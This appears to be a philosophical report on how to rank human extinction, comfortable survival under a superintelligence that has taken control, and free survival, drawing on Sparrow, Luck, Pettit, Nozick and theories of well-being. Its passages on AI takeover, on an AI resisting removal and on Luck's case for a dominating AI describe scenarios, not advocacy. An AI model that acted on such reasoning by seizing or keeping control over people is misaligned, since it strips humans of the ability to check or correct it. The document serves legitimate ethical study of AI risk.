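# How freedom from domination should count when human extinction is compared with survival under AI rule

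## The two outcomes and the question of how to compare them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world and humans cannot take it back. Human extinction is the most discussed result, but writers also consider futures in which people live on without power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the research, puts "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" at the severe end of the possible results of losing control of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity may survive and prosper but loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. How much better this is than extinction, and how much worse than a future in which people remain free, depends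 on what people lose by living under a power they cannot check, a condition political philosophers call domination.

Researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely after an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that large fractions of the population would die, though literal extinction seems unlikely. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Both claims concern only probability, but a decision about AI also depends on how bad each outcome would be.

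### The exchange between Sparrow and Luck

Two papers in the journal *AI & Society* address the question of value. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that once computers got control, they might, with luck, "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow criticizes the project of building "Friendly AI", a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human in virtually every domain) that reliably cares about human interests. He grants for the sake of argument that the project could succeed, but argues that humans would still be enslaved.

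Sparrow's main premise comes from Philip Pettit, a leading defender of republicanism, the tradition in which a free person is one who has no master. Freedom on this account requires more than the absence of obstacles. A slave whose owner leaves her alone is still unfree, because she can do as she likes only while he allows it. Sparrow adds the premise, taken for granted in the literature on superintelligence, that such a system could defeat human attempts to restrain it. Humans could therefore do as they liked only while the AI let them, however kind it was.

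Sparrow spends much of the paper rejecting ways to avoid this conclusion. He argues that an AI that interferes only when that serves human interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one, because power is compatible with freedom only where the people under it can contest its use and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. If the AI instead asks people what they want and acts as their executive, nothing prevents it from ceasing to ask. Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want anything contrary to human interests pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he argues that people would be free only if the AI could not act against them, even if it never would. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a system with its desires so tightly fixed would count as an agent.

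Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", by which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. People living with a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to those who feed them. He concludes that concern for freedom gives strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, whether or not anyone can make it friendly.

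*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) uses an analogy to explain why the friendly case matters so much. Passengers board a plane knowing that at worst it crashes and kills everyone, because at best it lands safely and the odds are good. If the best case were instead a hijacking that everyone survived after a traumatic few days, nobody would need to know the odds to refuse to board. Likewise, if the best that superintelligence offers is life as an AI's pet, and that life is bad, people can refuse to build superintelligence without estimating any probabilities.

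Luck then sets out Sparrow's argument in steps: people should want to be free; if they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them; and if they should not want that, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. A God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI could also interfere in human choices, would be beyond human control, and would fail the eyeball test. Anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least in its unqualified form.

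He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity to transform itself, people sink into decadence, and they plan to protect their luxury with a pre-emptive strike on any alien civilisation that has such an AI or is close to having one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life everywhere. In the second, the AI can act against human interests where appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck judges the future with the dominating AI to be better, though he concedes that it is not better for humanity by the interests humanity has at the time. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free" rather than maximally free, meaning as free as they can be under a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. He compares this to parenting, using the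 philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more.

Luck's two futures support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. In the bad future, humanity harms other sentient beings and dominates some of them, so someone who cared only about reducing domination might also prefer the future in which the AI intervenes. The comparison therefore does not isolate a trade of freedom against comfort or survival. Nor does it show that the loss of freedom counts for nothing. Luck writes that the value of interfering must be weighed against the loss of freedom, yet he concludes that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, lost freedom would not be the reason, so long as the right kind of agent held the power. But a loss of freedom still counts against an outcome when something else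 outweighs it. Luck does establish a more modest point against Sparrow, that a future containing domination may still be better than the alternatives, depending on what they are.

Extinction is one of those alternatives, and neither Sparrow nor Luck settles where it ranks. Sparrow calls the arrival of superintelligence disastrous and the future Minsky imagined dystopian, but his proposed alternative is a world that gives up the research, where people stay alive and have no machine master. He allows that there "might be some circumstances" in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he doesn't name them. Escaping extinction is the obvious candidate, and if he accepted it, he would be ranking life as a pet above extinction. Luck comes closer to a ranking, since in his analogy the crash is the worst case and the hijacking is less bad. But he stipulates that order to make a point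 about best cases, and he assumes in a footnote that the other options are not worse, which excludes the situation where staying on the ground is deadly. A reader might guess from these papers that extinction ranks last, but neither author says how much worse it is than life under a friendly master.

### Domination and the three outcomes

Pettit (1997), in *Republicanism*, holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. Interference includes more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker has latitude but not liberty,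 because speaking freely depends on the employer's permission.

Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, whether or not its decisions are cruel or capricious. In 1997 he explained it as power whose use need not track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), a survey of the debate, reports that he now favours the language of control. This change matters for Sparrow's hardest case, an AI whose design forces it to follow people's own view of their interests. Such an AI might not have arbitrary power under the 1997 definition, but under the later one that depends on whether the people themselves control it.

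Many theorists go further and treat domination as unjust by definition. Using that definition here would settle, before the outcomes are compared, that life under the AI contains an injustice. Pettit's definition describes who is able to do what to whom. It leaves open how bad domination is, including whether power that is never used is bad at all for a comfortable person.

Suppose that a ruling superintelligence is an agent and that it dominates the people under it. Luck grants this, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to expect it. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six requirements drawn from theories of government and of AI safety. By Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent governor dominates if citizens cannot effectively contest what it does. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when an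 interference is arbitrary, and Rost argues that a permanent and radical gap in ability, which better institutions would not close, threatens their capacity to tell.

Extinction (E) is the outcome in which an AI's takeover leaves no humans alive. In custodial survival, or custody (C), humans live on permanently and in comfort under an AI whose power they cannot check. In free survival (F), humans live on and no AI dominates them. Custody is narrower than the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, which may also arise through gradual delegation and need not be comfortable. Free survival is compatible with advanced AI and with humans dominating one another as they do now. An actual takeover might kill billions but not everyone, a mixed outcome that these three cases leave out.

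Comfort here means health, pleasure, company, security and everything else that makes a life go well, except freedom from domination. Well-being means how good a life is for the person who lives it. The two terms are kept separate because philosophers disagree about whether freedom from domination is part of well-being.

### Ranking outcomes and limiting actions

An outcome ranking orders states of the world from better to worse. It differs from a rule about what an agent may do, which can hold even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome. Suppose a laboratory could prevent a rival system from killing everyone by handing the world to a custodial AI. One person might judge custody far better than extinction and still deny that any laboratory has the right to put humanity under a master. Another might permit the handover while thinking its result barely better than extinction.

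Sparrow and Luck both draw conclusions about how people should or may act from claims about how good or bad outcomes are. Sparrow argues that a condition is bad and concludes that researchers should reconsider their work. Luck argues that one future is better than another and concludes that domination is sometimes permissible. Each argument needs a further premise about how the value of outcomes affects what agents may do, and people who reject that premise can accept either claim about value without accepting the conclusion drawn from it.

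Freedom from domination can enter the comparison in four ways. It may be part of well-being, so that living under a master's power makes a person's life go worse for them, much as illness does. It may be the object of a right that limits what anyone may do to people, in which case the ranking of outcomes needs some other basis. It may have lexical priority over comfort, which means that no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of it. Or self-government may have final value, meaning value for its own sake, and so add to the worth of a future even if it makes no one's life go better.

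### A numerical example

This report compares these treatments using a single example. In both custody and free survival, each generation contains 8 billion people. Each life has a comfort score of 90 in custody and 70 in free survival. Extinction counts as 0. An outcome's value is the sum of the values of its lives, unless a later calculation uses another rule.

| Outcome | People per generation | Comfort per life | Total comfort per generation |
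|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (E) | 0 | – | 0 |
| Custody (C) | 8 billion | 90 | 720 billion |
| Free survival (F) | 8 billion | 70 | 560 billion |

The numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements. Custody is deliberately the more comfortable outcome. If free people also had more comfortable lives, free survival would score higher even for someone who gave freedom no weight, so the example would not test the effect of valuing freedom. The populations are equal so that the result doesn't depend on how many people an AI chooses to keep. If both futures last for the same number of generations, the ratio between their totals is the same whatever that number is.

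Extinction counts as zero because no lives remain to add up. This leaves out the suffering and loss of those the takeover kills. Where zero lies on the scale for a single life is a separate question, which matters if domination is bad in itself and not just the absence of a good.

Each treatment of freedom must yield two quantities, or include a reason why it can't. They are the value of custody minus the value of extinction (C − E), and the value of free survival minus the value of custody (F − C). If only comfort counts, these are 720 billion and −160 billion per generation. Custody therefore provides more comfort than free survival, and any treatment that ranks free survival first must assign freedom enough value to outweigh the difference.

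The size of the gaps matters as well as their sign, because people have to choose without knowing which outcome will follow. Redwood Research suggests that, on typical worldviews, it should make little difference to anyone's actions whether a takeover by misaligned AI has a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. It would make an enormous difference to someone who counted only comfort. If every takeover ends in either extinction or custody, a takeover with a 90 per cent chance of extinction has an expected total of 72 billion per generation, far below the 560 billion of free survival. With a 10 per cent chance, the expected total is 648 billion, and the takeover becomes the better option in expectation. Someone who finds that result unacceptable can give freedom a value that the comfort figures leave out, or can accept the figures and deny that anyone may act on them.

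## Domination as a loss of well-being

The simplest way to give freedom a value that the comfort figures leave out is to treat its loss as one more thing that makes a life go worse. This puts the loss on the same scale as comfort, so a large enough gain in health or company can make up for it.

This way of counting fits how people judge relationships that involve dependence, such as the parenting that Luck appeals to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* replies that arguments from parenthood confuse the value of a whole with the value of its parts. Parenthood can be good overall even if the arbitrary power in it is bad. That power is bad if the relationship would be better with less of it and everything else unchanged, and the introduction of children's legal rights suggests that it would. Custody can be compared in the same way with an equally comfortable world in which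 people could check the AI. Someone who thinks people's lives would go better in that world accepts that domination makes lives worse, even if they think custody is good overall. *Republicanism* calls republican freedom "one good among others" and says that theorists still have to work out how much it weighs.

The loss of well-being can also vary with the degree of domination. Pettit (2010), in *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese translation of a 1996 essay, observes that an employer may dominate a worker on the job and not at home, and thinks it better to have a master in fewer and less central parts of life. Domination under custody is extreme in every respect, because nothing checks the AI and its power extends to every choice. But a custodian might stop the violent husbands and bullying employers who remain in free survival. The example leaves out domination among humans to isolate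 the AI's, and including it would make custody compare better with free survival.

### The harms of having a master

Domination could make a life worse by causing other bad things, such as fear. It could also make a life worse directly, if running one's own life is part of living well. These two claims require different evidence. A custodian that treats people kindly might prevent the first kind of loss, but not the second.

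Pettit's reasons for opposing domination mostly concern its effects. In *Republicanism*, he argues that people with a master suffer from uncertainty, the need to placate the powerful and a loss of standing. In *Freedom as non-domination*, McBride (2015) notes that Pettit calls non-domination a "primary good", meaning something people have reason to want whatever else they want. On McBride's reading, Pettit treats it as a background condition that gives people room to choose, not as an account of the good life.

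A person whose master may interfere at any moment lives with uncertainty, because they cannot predict the interference or plan around it. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on domination, race and gender, reports the traditional republican claim that even slaves whose masters leave them alone live in "permanent uncertainty". The paper also discusses people who fear sexual assault even though an attack is unlikely. Such fear can spoil a person's life even if what they fear never happens.

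But uncertainty can fall while domination stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference, which makes him better off in some respect but no freer. People under a custodial AI might undergo a similar change over generations. Those who lived through the takeover would have good reason to be afraid, whereas their distant descendants, after centuries of good treatment, might hardly think about the danger.

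Dependence also gives people a reason to keep the master's goodwill. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy /Justice 146*, a newspaper essay on Pettit, describes how people in this position learn to weigh their words, avoid certain opinions and choose when and with whom to speak, though they may feel no explicit fear. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence for the same reason. However, people would gain nothing by flattering an AI that left them alone whatever they said about it, although they might still flatter it to be safe if they could not be sure of its indifference.

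The harm to standing depends on both sides knowing about the domination, and so does the eyeball test. In his 1996 essay, Pettit reasons that everyone has a pressing interest in knowing whether they are in someone else's power, and that the sources of that power, such as strength, money or office, are usually easy to see. Both sides therefore normally know about the domination, and each knows that the other knows.

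Pettit qualifies this argument in two ways that make it harder to apply to an AI. He links standing to the ability to look another agent in the eye "at least when that agent is a person", which leaves it unclear whether people lose standing before a machine. He also makes an exception for hidden manipulation, because its victims may not know that anyone has power over them. If an AI ruled secretly, people might not feel inferior. Even if it ruled openly, they would all be in the same position and could still meet one another as equals.

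Fear and humiliation already reduce comfort as the example defines it, so if the score of 90 for custody takes them into account, subtracting more for them counts the same suffering twice. Someone who relies on Pettit's reasons should argue instead that 90 is too high, perhaps because whoever chose it considered medicine and entertainment but overlooked fear. The size of the correction would then be an empirical question. It might be 5 points under a reassuring custodian and 50 under a frightening one.

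The example also weakens the argument from primary goods. Non-domination helps people get other things because it protects them if a powerful agent turns against them. Pettit contrasts this protection with the position of someone who escapes interference through luck, cunning or servility, and who would suffer it if any of these failed. Custody as defined here is permanently comfortable, so people would never need the protection. Anyone who still counts domination as a loss of well-being has to argue that it is bad for people apart from its effects.

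### Autonomy as part of a good life

Joseph Raz gives one such argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy in this sense requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough food to keep him from suffering. The man can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices can shape his life. Most people would think his life poor even if he got used to it.

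James Griffin reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls prudential values, the things that make a life better for the person living it. His list in *Well-Being* (1986) consists of accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and the components of a characteristically human existence, including autonomy and liberty. He holds that a person can reasonably refuse to let someone else take charge of her life even if she keeps making a mess of it and the other person would do better. This view bears directly on custody, since a superintelligence might well run people's lives better than they could.

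In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker also counts autonomy as an element of well-being, along with pleasure, friendship, significant achievement and important knowledge. He excludes the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life, though people admire both.

Other lists leave autonomy out. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A custodian could provide a good deal of all five. *William Frankena's list of terminal values*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes a much longer list that includes freedom separately from peace and security. But Frankena was listing things that people value for their own sake, and some of them, such as a just distribution of goods, need not benefit the person who values them. Freedom's presence on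 a list therefore doesn't settle whether it is part of well-being. The better evidence is the judgement behind Griffin's entry, that a life managed by someone else is worse for the person who lives it even if the manager is competent.

Raz holds that autonomy is essential to well-being for people in societies like the modern West, where institutions such as marriage and careers are built around individual choice. He does not claim that people need autonomy to flourish in every kind of society. This limit matters more for a permanent outcome than for most political questions, because institutions might come to depend much less on choice after many generations under AI rule. On Raz's view, people might then need autonomy less, so a deduction for lost autonomy based on his argument could shrink over time. A deduction based on Griffin's list would not, because Griffin ties autonomy to human existence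 in general.

Both arguments also need the premise that meaningful autonomy depends on freedom from domination, because the two are different things. A custodian that never interferes does not coerce or manipulate anyone, and it may leave people with more options than they have today, so they could be highly autonomous by Raz's conditions. Pettit makes the connection in a passage that McBride quotes. He says that people can be free from domination without mastering themselves, but that there can hardly be any meaningful self-mastery without freedom from domination.

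In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) gives a reason to think that domination can reduce autonomy even without interference. Suppose all the doors in front of a person are open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. Pettit calls this standby control and says the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge of what the person does. If being the author of one's life means being in charge of it, the person has lost some autonomy even if every door stays open. Someone who thinks authorship depends only on making and carrying out one's own plans will disagree.

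The case for a loss is stronger for the choice of whether custody continues. Pettit distinguishes standby control from active control, which an agent has if it hinders an option in advance or would hinder it if anyone chose it. A custodian may have only standby control over what people eat, study or believe. But if the custodian would stop any attempt to remove it, it has active control over whether custody continues. People in custody therefore lack a real option that people in free survival have, even if nobody ever tries to remove the custodian. It is less clear how much lacking this option reduces a person's well-being, since most people now have little say over the basic shape of their society.

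### Losses that nobody feels

Theories of well-being disagree about whether a loss can count if the person never feels it. A hedonist holds that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and so subtracts nothing for domination if the custodian never interferes and people are content. If their position distresses them, the distress matters, but the comfort score already reflects it. A hedonist therefore leaves custody's comfort score unchanged, and a score of 90 puts custody 20 points per life above free survival.

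On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Domination is then bad for someone who wants to have no master, but it may do no harm to someone who has never wanted that, as might be true of many people born into custody. The harm therefore depends on whether people adapt their desires to being dominated. Pettit uses Isaiah Berlin's example of a prisoner who learns to appreciate prison life. If freedom were only a matter of getting what one wants, the prisoner could free himself by changing his wants, which is absurd.

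Berlin's objection works less well against a theory of well-being. A prisoner who has come to like prison is still locked up, but he may have a better life than one who spends every day longing to leave. Some desire theorists avoid the problem by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed and had formed them in better conditions. People born into custody might then count as wanting freedom even though they never think about it. But it is hard to predict what people who had never lived any other way would want under those conditions.

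Desire theorists also have to decide how to treat desires that are satisfied or frustrated without the person noticing. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, gives the example of wanting people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish. Their flourishing surely wouldn't make his own life better. An "experience requirement", under which only what enters a person's experience can affect their well-being, would explain why. It would also imply that someone who wanted to have no master, and never discovered that she had one, lost no well-being. But Griffin points out that a list of goods can exclude the flourishing of distant descendants without this requirement. A desire theorist could exclude it too, by counting only desires about one's own life, which include the wish to have no master.

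An objective-list theory holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If autonomy is on the list and standby control reduces it, everyone in custody has lost something good for them. *The Elements of Well-Being* argues that a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires can still be of low quality if it lacks the goods on the list.

The theories give these results for a custodian that never interferes:

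| Theory | People know and mind | People know and don't mind | People don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Loss of comfort only | No loss | No loss |
| Desire theory | Loss | No loss, unless informed desires count | Loss if they want no master and unfelt frustration counts |
| Objective list including autonomy | Loss, if standby control reduces autonomy | The same loss | The same loss |

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of whether a loss that a person never feels can make her life worse. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone could believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life. They want to do certain things as well as experience doing them,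 to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. If a life in the tank is worse for the person even though it feels at least as good, hedonism is false.

The test has weaknesses. People may refuse because they are attached to their current lives, because they doubt that the machine will work, or for the sake of something other than their own well-being. Still, many people would think it a misfortune for a child to spend her whole life in the tank without knowing it, and neither attachment nor distrust of the machine easily explains that judgement.

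Even if the test succeeds, it shows only that some unfelt losses count. Unlike people in the tank, people in custody can write real novels and make real friends, and nothing in the example requires the AI to deceive them about the world. They have most of what Nozick says the machine leaves out. Someone can therefore refuse the machine and still think that an unused power does not make a good life worse. A test of domination itself would have to compare two lives with the same experiences and the same real achievements, only one of which has a doorkeeper. Intuitions about that comparison vary much more than intuitions about the tank.

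### Two ways to calculate the loss

If domination makes each life in custody worse, the simplest calculation subtracts a fixed amount from the comfort score. With a deduction of 30, a life in custody is worth 90 − 30 = 60, which is 60 points above extinction and 10 below free survival.

The ranking changes at two points. At a deduction of 20, custody and free survival are equal, because both are worth 70 per life. At a deduction of 90, custody is worth nothing, the same as extinction. Anywhere between these points, free survival ranks first, custody second and extinction last. Much of the view's appeal comes from this wide range, because a person who is unsure where in it the deduction falls can still be sure of the order.

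Another calculation reduces the value of comfort by a fraction to account for domination. If domination halves that value, a life in custody is worth 45, compared with 70 for free survival and 0 for extinction. Custody and free survival are worth the same if the fraction lost is two-ninths, or about 22 per cent. Custody is better than extinction unless domination removes the whole value of comfort.

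| Loss from domination | Value of a life in custody | C − E per generation | F − C per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 720 billion | −160 billion |
| 20 points | 70 | 560 billion | 0 |
| 30 points | 60 | 480 billion | 80 billion |
| Half of comfort | 45 | 360 billion | 200 billion |
| 90 points | 0 | 0 | 560 billion |

Comfort alone looked inadequate because it made a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of extinction better in expectation than free survival. Either calculation can remove that result. With a deduction of 30 points, even a takeover certain to end in custody is worth 480 billion per generation, against 560 billion for free survival. The chance of extinction still matters a great deal, since the expected value of a takeover is 432 billion if that chance is 10 per cent and 48 billion if it is 90 per cent. To agree with Redwood Research that this difference should hardly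 affect anyone's actions, a person using these numbers would need a much larger deduction. With a deduction of 83 points, for instance, a life in custody is worth 7, and the expected values of the two takeovers differ by about 45 billion, or 8 per cent of the value of free survival.

The choice between subtracting and scaling depends on why domination is bad. Subtracting makes sense if autonomy is a separate good, whose loss lowers well-being by the same amount however comfortable a person is. Scaling makes sense if comforts are worth less when a person has them only because someone else permits them. A scholar who knows that the AI could have withheld any document, and who cannot check whether it did, has a weaker claim to understand the past than one with open archives. Someone who builds a school that the AI could close on a whim has achieved something less secure, and perhaps less fully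 her own, than someone who builds it by right.

This reasoning applies better to some goods than to others. A warm bath is just as pleasant when it requires someone's permission, and a cure for a disease works just as well. Suppose that 60 of custody's 90 points come from pleasure, health and security, which keep their full value, and 30 come from achievement and knowledge, which lose half. A life in custody is then worth 75 points, which is still better than free survival. Reducing the total to 45 would require that needing permission also halve the value of goods like a warm bath, which is much harder to defend.

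Hooker gives a reason to resist the most extreme form of scaling. He rejects the view that the elements of well-being must be combined for any of them to improve a life. If he is right, pleasure benefits a person who has no autonomy, so domination cannot remove the whole value of comfort. His argument still allows a partial loss, since pleasure could benefit that person less than it would benefit someone with autonomy. But if comfort loses only a fraction of its value, custody remains better than extinction.

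The two calculations also give different results when comfort is low. If life in custody had a comfort score of only 20, subtracting 30 would make it worth −10, which is worse than extinction, while halving it would leave 10. Domination can therefore outweigh everything good in a life when it is subtracted, but not when it scales the score down. This is a reason to prefer scaling for anyone who finds it absurd that a power nobody uses could make a mildly pleasant life worse than none.

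### Whether enough comfort makes up for any subjection

If freedom is one good among others, then enough of the others can outweigh it. Suppose free survival is worth 70. If domination deducts 30, raising comfort under custody from 90 to 101 would make custody better than free survival. If domination instead halves the value of comfort, comfort would have to exceed 140, but some finite amount would still be enough. Many people find this conclusion repugnant. The pampered slave in a rich Roman household is a standard republican example because no quantity of good food seems to make up for his position.

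Defenders of the view can reply that the loss of freedom may be a large deduction from well-being. If human lives can't score above 100 for comfort, any deduction greater than 30 keeps custody below free survival in the example, whatever the custodian offers. The pampered slave then poses no difficulty, because no household could supply enough comfort to compensate him. When people say that nothing could make up for slavery, they may mean that nothing anyone has ever offered could.

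This reply is less convincing for a superintelligence than for a Roman household. A system that could cure every disease and greatly extend life might make people far more comfortable than anyone has ever been, and nobody knows where the limit lies. The more comfortable the custody, the larger the deduction needed to rank free survival above it. If the custody has a comfort score of 165, the deduction must exceed 95. But any deduction above 90 makes the original custody, with its comfort score of 90, worse than extinction. A fixed deduction therefore cannot rank free survival above very comfortable custody without also implying that quite comfortable people under a master would be better off not existing.

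Scaling avoids that conclusion. If domination removes nine-tenths of the value of comfort, a custodian would have to provide a score above 700 to beat free survival, and the original custody would still be worth 9 points per life, slightly more than extinction. But custody is then only 72 billion points per generation better than extinction and 488 billion worse than free survival, so avoiding extinction achieves little unless people also stay free. A person who believes that survival under a kind master would be far better than extinction has to accept a smaller fraction, which also gives freedom less weight.

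Whether custody scores better than free survival also depends on how comfortable free people are. If life in free survival scored only 30, because of war or disease, custody would be better even with a deduction of 30. That seems less repugnant than the case of the pampered slave. People in desperate conditions might reasonably think they would live better under a master who fed and protected them, and experiments and surveys can show how people make such trades. A larger population can also make custody score higher. With a deduction of 30, a custodian that kept 10 billion people alive would produce 600 billion points per generation, more than 8 billion free people would. But that result comes from adding up lives, and it would arise for any good that a smaller population enjoyed more of.

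Part of the repugnance may also come from imagining the person who offers the bargain. A slave owner cannot justify himself by pointing to his slaves' generous rations, even if some of them live better than poor free labourers. Someone who counts domination as a loss of well-being can agree that the slave owner does wrong, but the loss alone does not explain why he may not make up for it with better food.

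## Domination as a wrong that limits what may be done

A right can explain why better food does not settle the matter. The slave owner took something without permission and then decided for himself what to give in return. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers why people may not do whatever they like to one another as long as they compensate the victim fully, leaving her as well off, by her own judgement, as she was before. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, a textbook chapter, reports two of his reasons. Someone who pays only full compensation keeps the whole gain from an exchange whose terms the victim never got to negotiate. Also, if people were generally allowed to break others' arms and pay for them, everyone would be afraid.

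An AI that takes over and then provides comfort has likewise decided on its own what compensation is enough. Someone might think that domination lowers her well-being by 10 points, yet rate her life in custody at 80 even after that loss, compared with 70 in free survival. By her own judgement, the AI has more than compensated her. She can still object that it needed her consent. Her complaint is about what the AI did, and she can make it without claiming that her life is going badly.

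### Rights as constraints and rights as goals

Under what Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", an agent should minimise rights violations, even if that means committing one to prevent several. Nozick instead regards rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do even when breaking them would produce fewer violations overall. Suppose a sheriff could calm a mob by executing a man he knows to be innocent, and the mob would otherwise violate the rights of many more people. A minimiser should execute the man, but a side constraint forbids it. *PHILOSOPHY 33*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that the sheriff faces no conflict of duties, because the constraint forbids him to kill but does not require him to prevent others from killing.

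Nozick's main reason for side constraints is that people are separate. A person sacrificed for others has only one life and gets no greater good in return for losing it. Talk of an overall social good hides this, because the benefits go to other people. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, adds that side constraints protect people's capacity to shape their lives according to an overall plan, which Nozick thought necessary for a meaningful life.

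Critics doubt that these reasons support constraints as strict as Nozick's. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, Arneson (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might mean that benefits to others do not simply cancel a harm, but it would not follow that no benefit could ever justify the harm. In his chapter *Consequentialism* (1986), Raz objects that the constraints rule out only trade-offs that people have already judged impermissible on other grounds. If he is right, calling freedom from domination a side constraint does not show that imposing custody is wrong, because the constraint rules out custody only if there are already other grounds for thinking it wrong.

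This limit is harder to defend when a laboratory could install a custodial AI to stop a rival system from killing everyone. In the mob case, one man suffers for the benefit of others. The laboratory would subject the same people it saved to AI rule, and each of them would get a life worth 90 instead of death. Nozick's point about separate persons therefore gives them little reason to complain. They could complain that the laboratory made the decision for them, but extinction would completely destroy their capacity to shape their lives.

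### Why Pettit treats non-domination as a goal

Saenz (2008), in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism*, reports that Pettit departs from Nozick by treating non-domination as a goal for the state to promote, where others would have the state honour it as a constraint. Pettit concedes that this would be a problem if promoting non-domination required arrangements that people found morally repulsive. They might then doubt that it was the right ideal, or conclude that the state should honour it after all. He thinks the problem does not arise, because the institutions that best promote non-domination fit people's considered moral judgements.

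He and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave a more specific argument in *Not Just Deserts* (1990). On their view, freedom requires assured protection that everyone knows about. If officials were ready to frame an innocent person whenever doing so would protect more people, nobody would have that assurance, so their readiness would reduce freedom even if it prevented some riots. An official who wants to promote freedom therefore has a reason to treat people's rights as fixed.

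This argument relies on officials having to act repeatedly and in public view. A laboratory that hands the world to an AI acts only once, and the public cannot hold it to account afterwards. Suppose a rival AI would dominate 8 billion people in each of 100 generations, and the laboratory could prevent this by installing an AI that would dominate 8 billion people in each of 10 generations and then shut down. If the laboratory should minimise domination, it should install its own AI, because 80 billion dominated lives are fewer than 800 billion, but a side constraint against subjecting people to a master forbids the laboratory from doing so.

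Republicans need not follow Pettit here. McBride suggests detaching non-domination from Pettit's consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong depending on the value of their results, so that non-domination fits more easily into a wider theory of equality. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, allow for versions in which non-domination is a side constraint, has strict priority over other principles, or has some degree of priority among several principles. They state the principle itself as a demand to design policies and institutions to minimise domination as far as feasible.

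That wording works for institutions because it assumes people will live under them. Used to rank outcomes, it would favour extinction, which leaves nobody to dominate. Promoting the number of people free from domination gives a different result, since that number is zero in both extinction and custody, and 8 billion per generation in free survival. Anyone who treats non-domination as a goal therefore has to specify which quantity to promote before comparing custody with extinction.

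### The case from personal status

Nozick himself raised the main puzzle about side constraints. If violations are bad, it seems irrational to forbid a violation that would prevent several others. Samuel Scheffler developed the objection in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), and philosophers now call it the paradox of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

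Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1996), and Thomas Nagel, in "Personal Rights and Public Space" (1995), reply by appealing to the victim's status rather than to the agent's wish to avoid killing anyone herself, which seems self-indulgent when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose that killing one person would stop five other killings. If morality permitted this, it would be permissible to kill anyone, including the five, for such a purpose. If morality forbids it, everyone has a higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability. The five keep that status even if they are killed, because killing them is still impermissible. More people die under the prohibition, but what others may do to a person matters as well as what happens to her.

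The same reasoning applies to domination. If anyone may put humanity under a master when the benefits are large enough, then human beings are creatures that others may own for a good enough reason. Many people would find that status demeaning even if nobody ever acted on the permission.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected in 1996 that inviolability is only one way to have high status. People also have high status if others may not ignore their need for rescue. He calls this "unignorability", and a prohibition that leaves the five to die gives them less of it. Another difficulty, which Nagel acknowledges, is that it looks odd to argue that people have a certain status because it would be better if they did.

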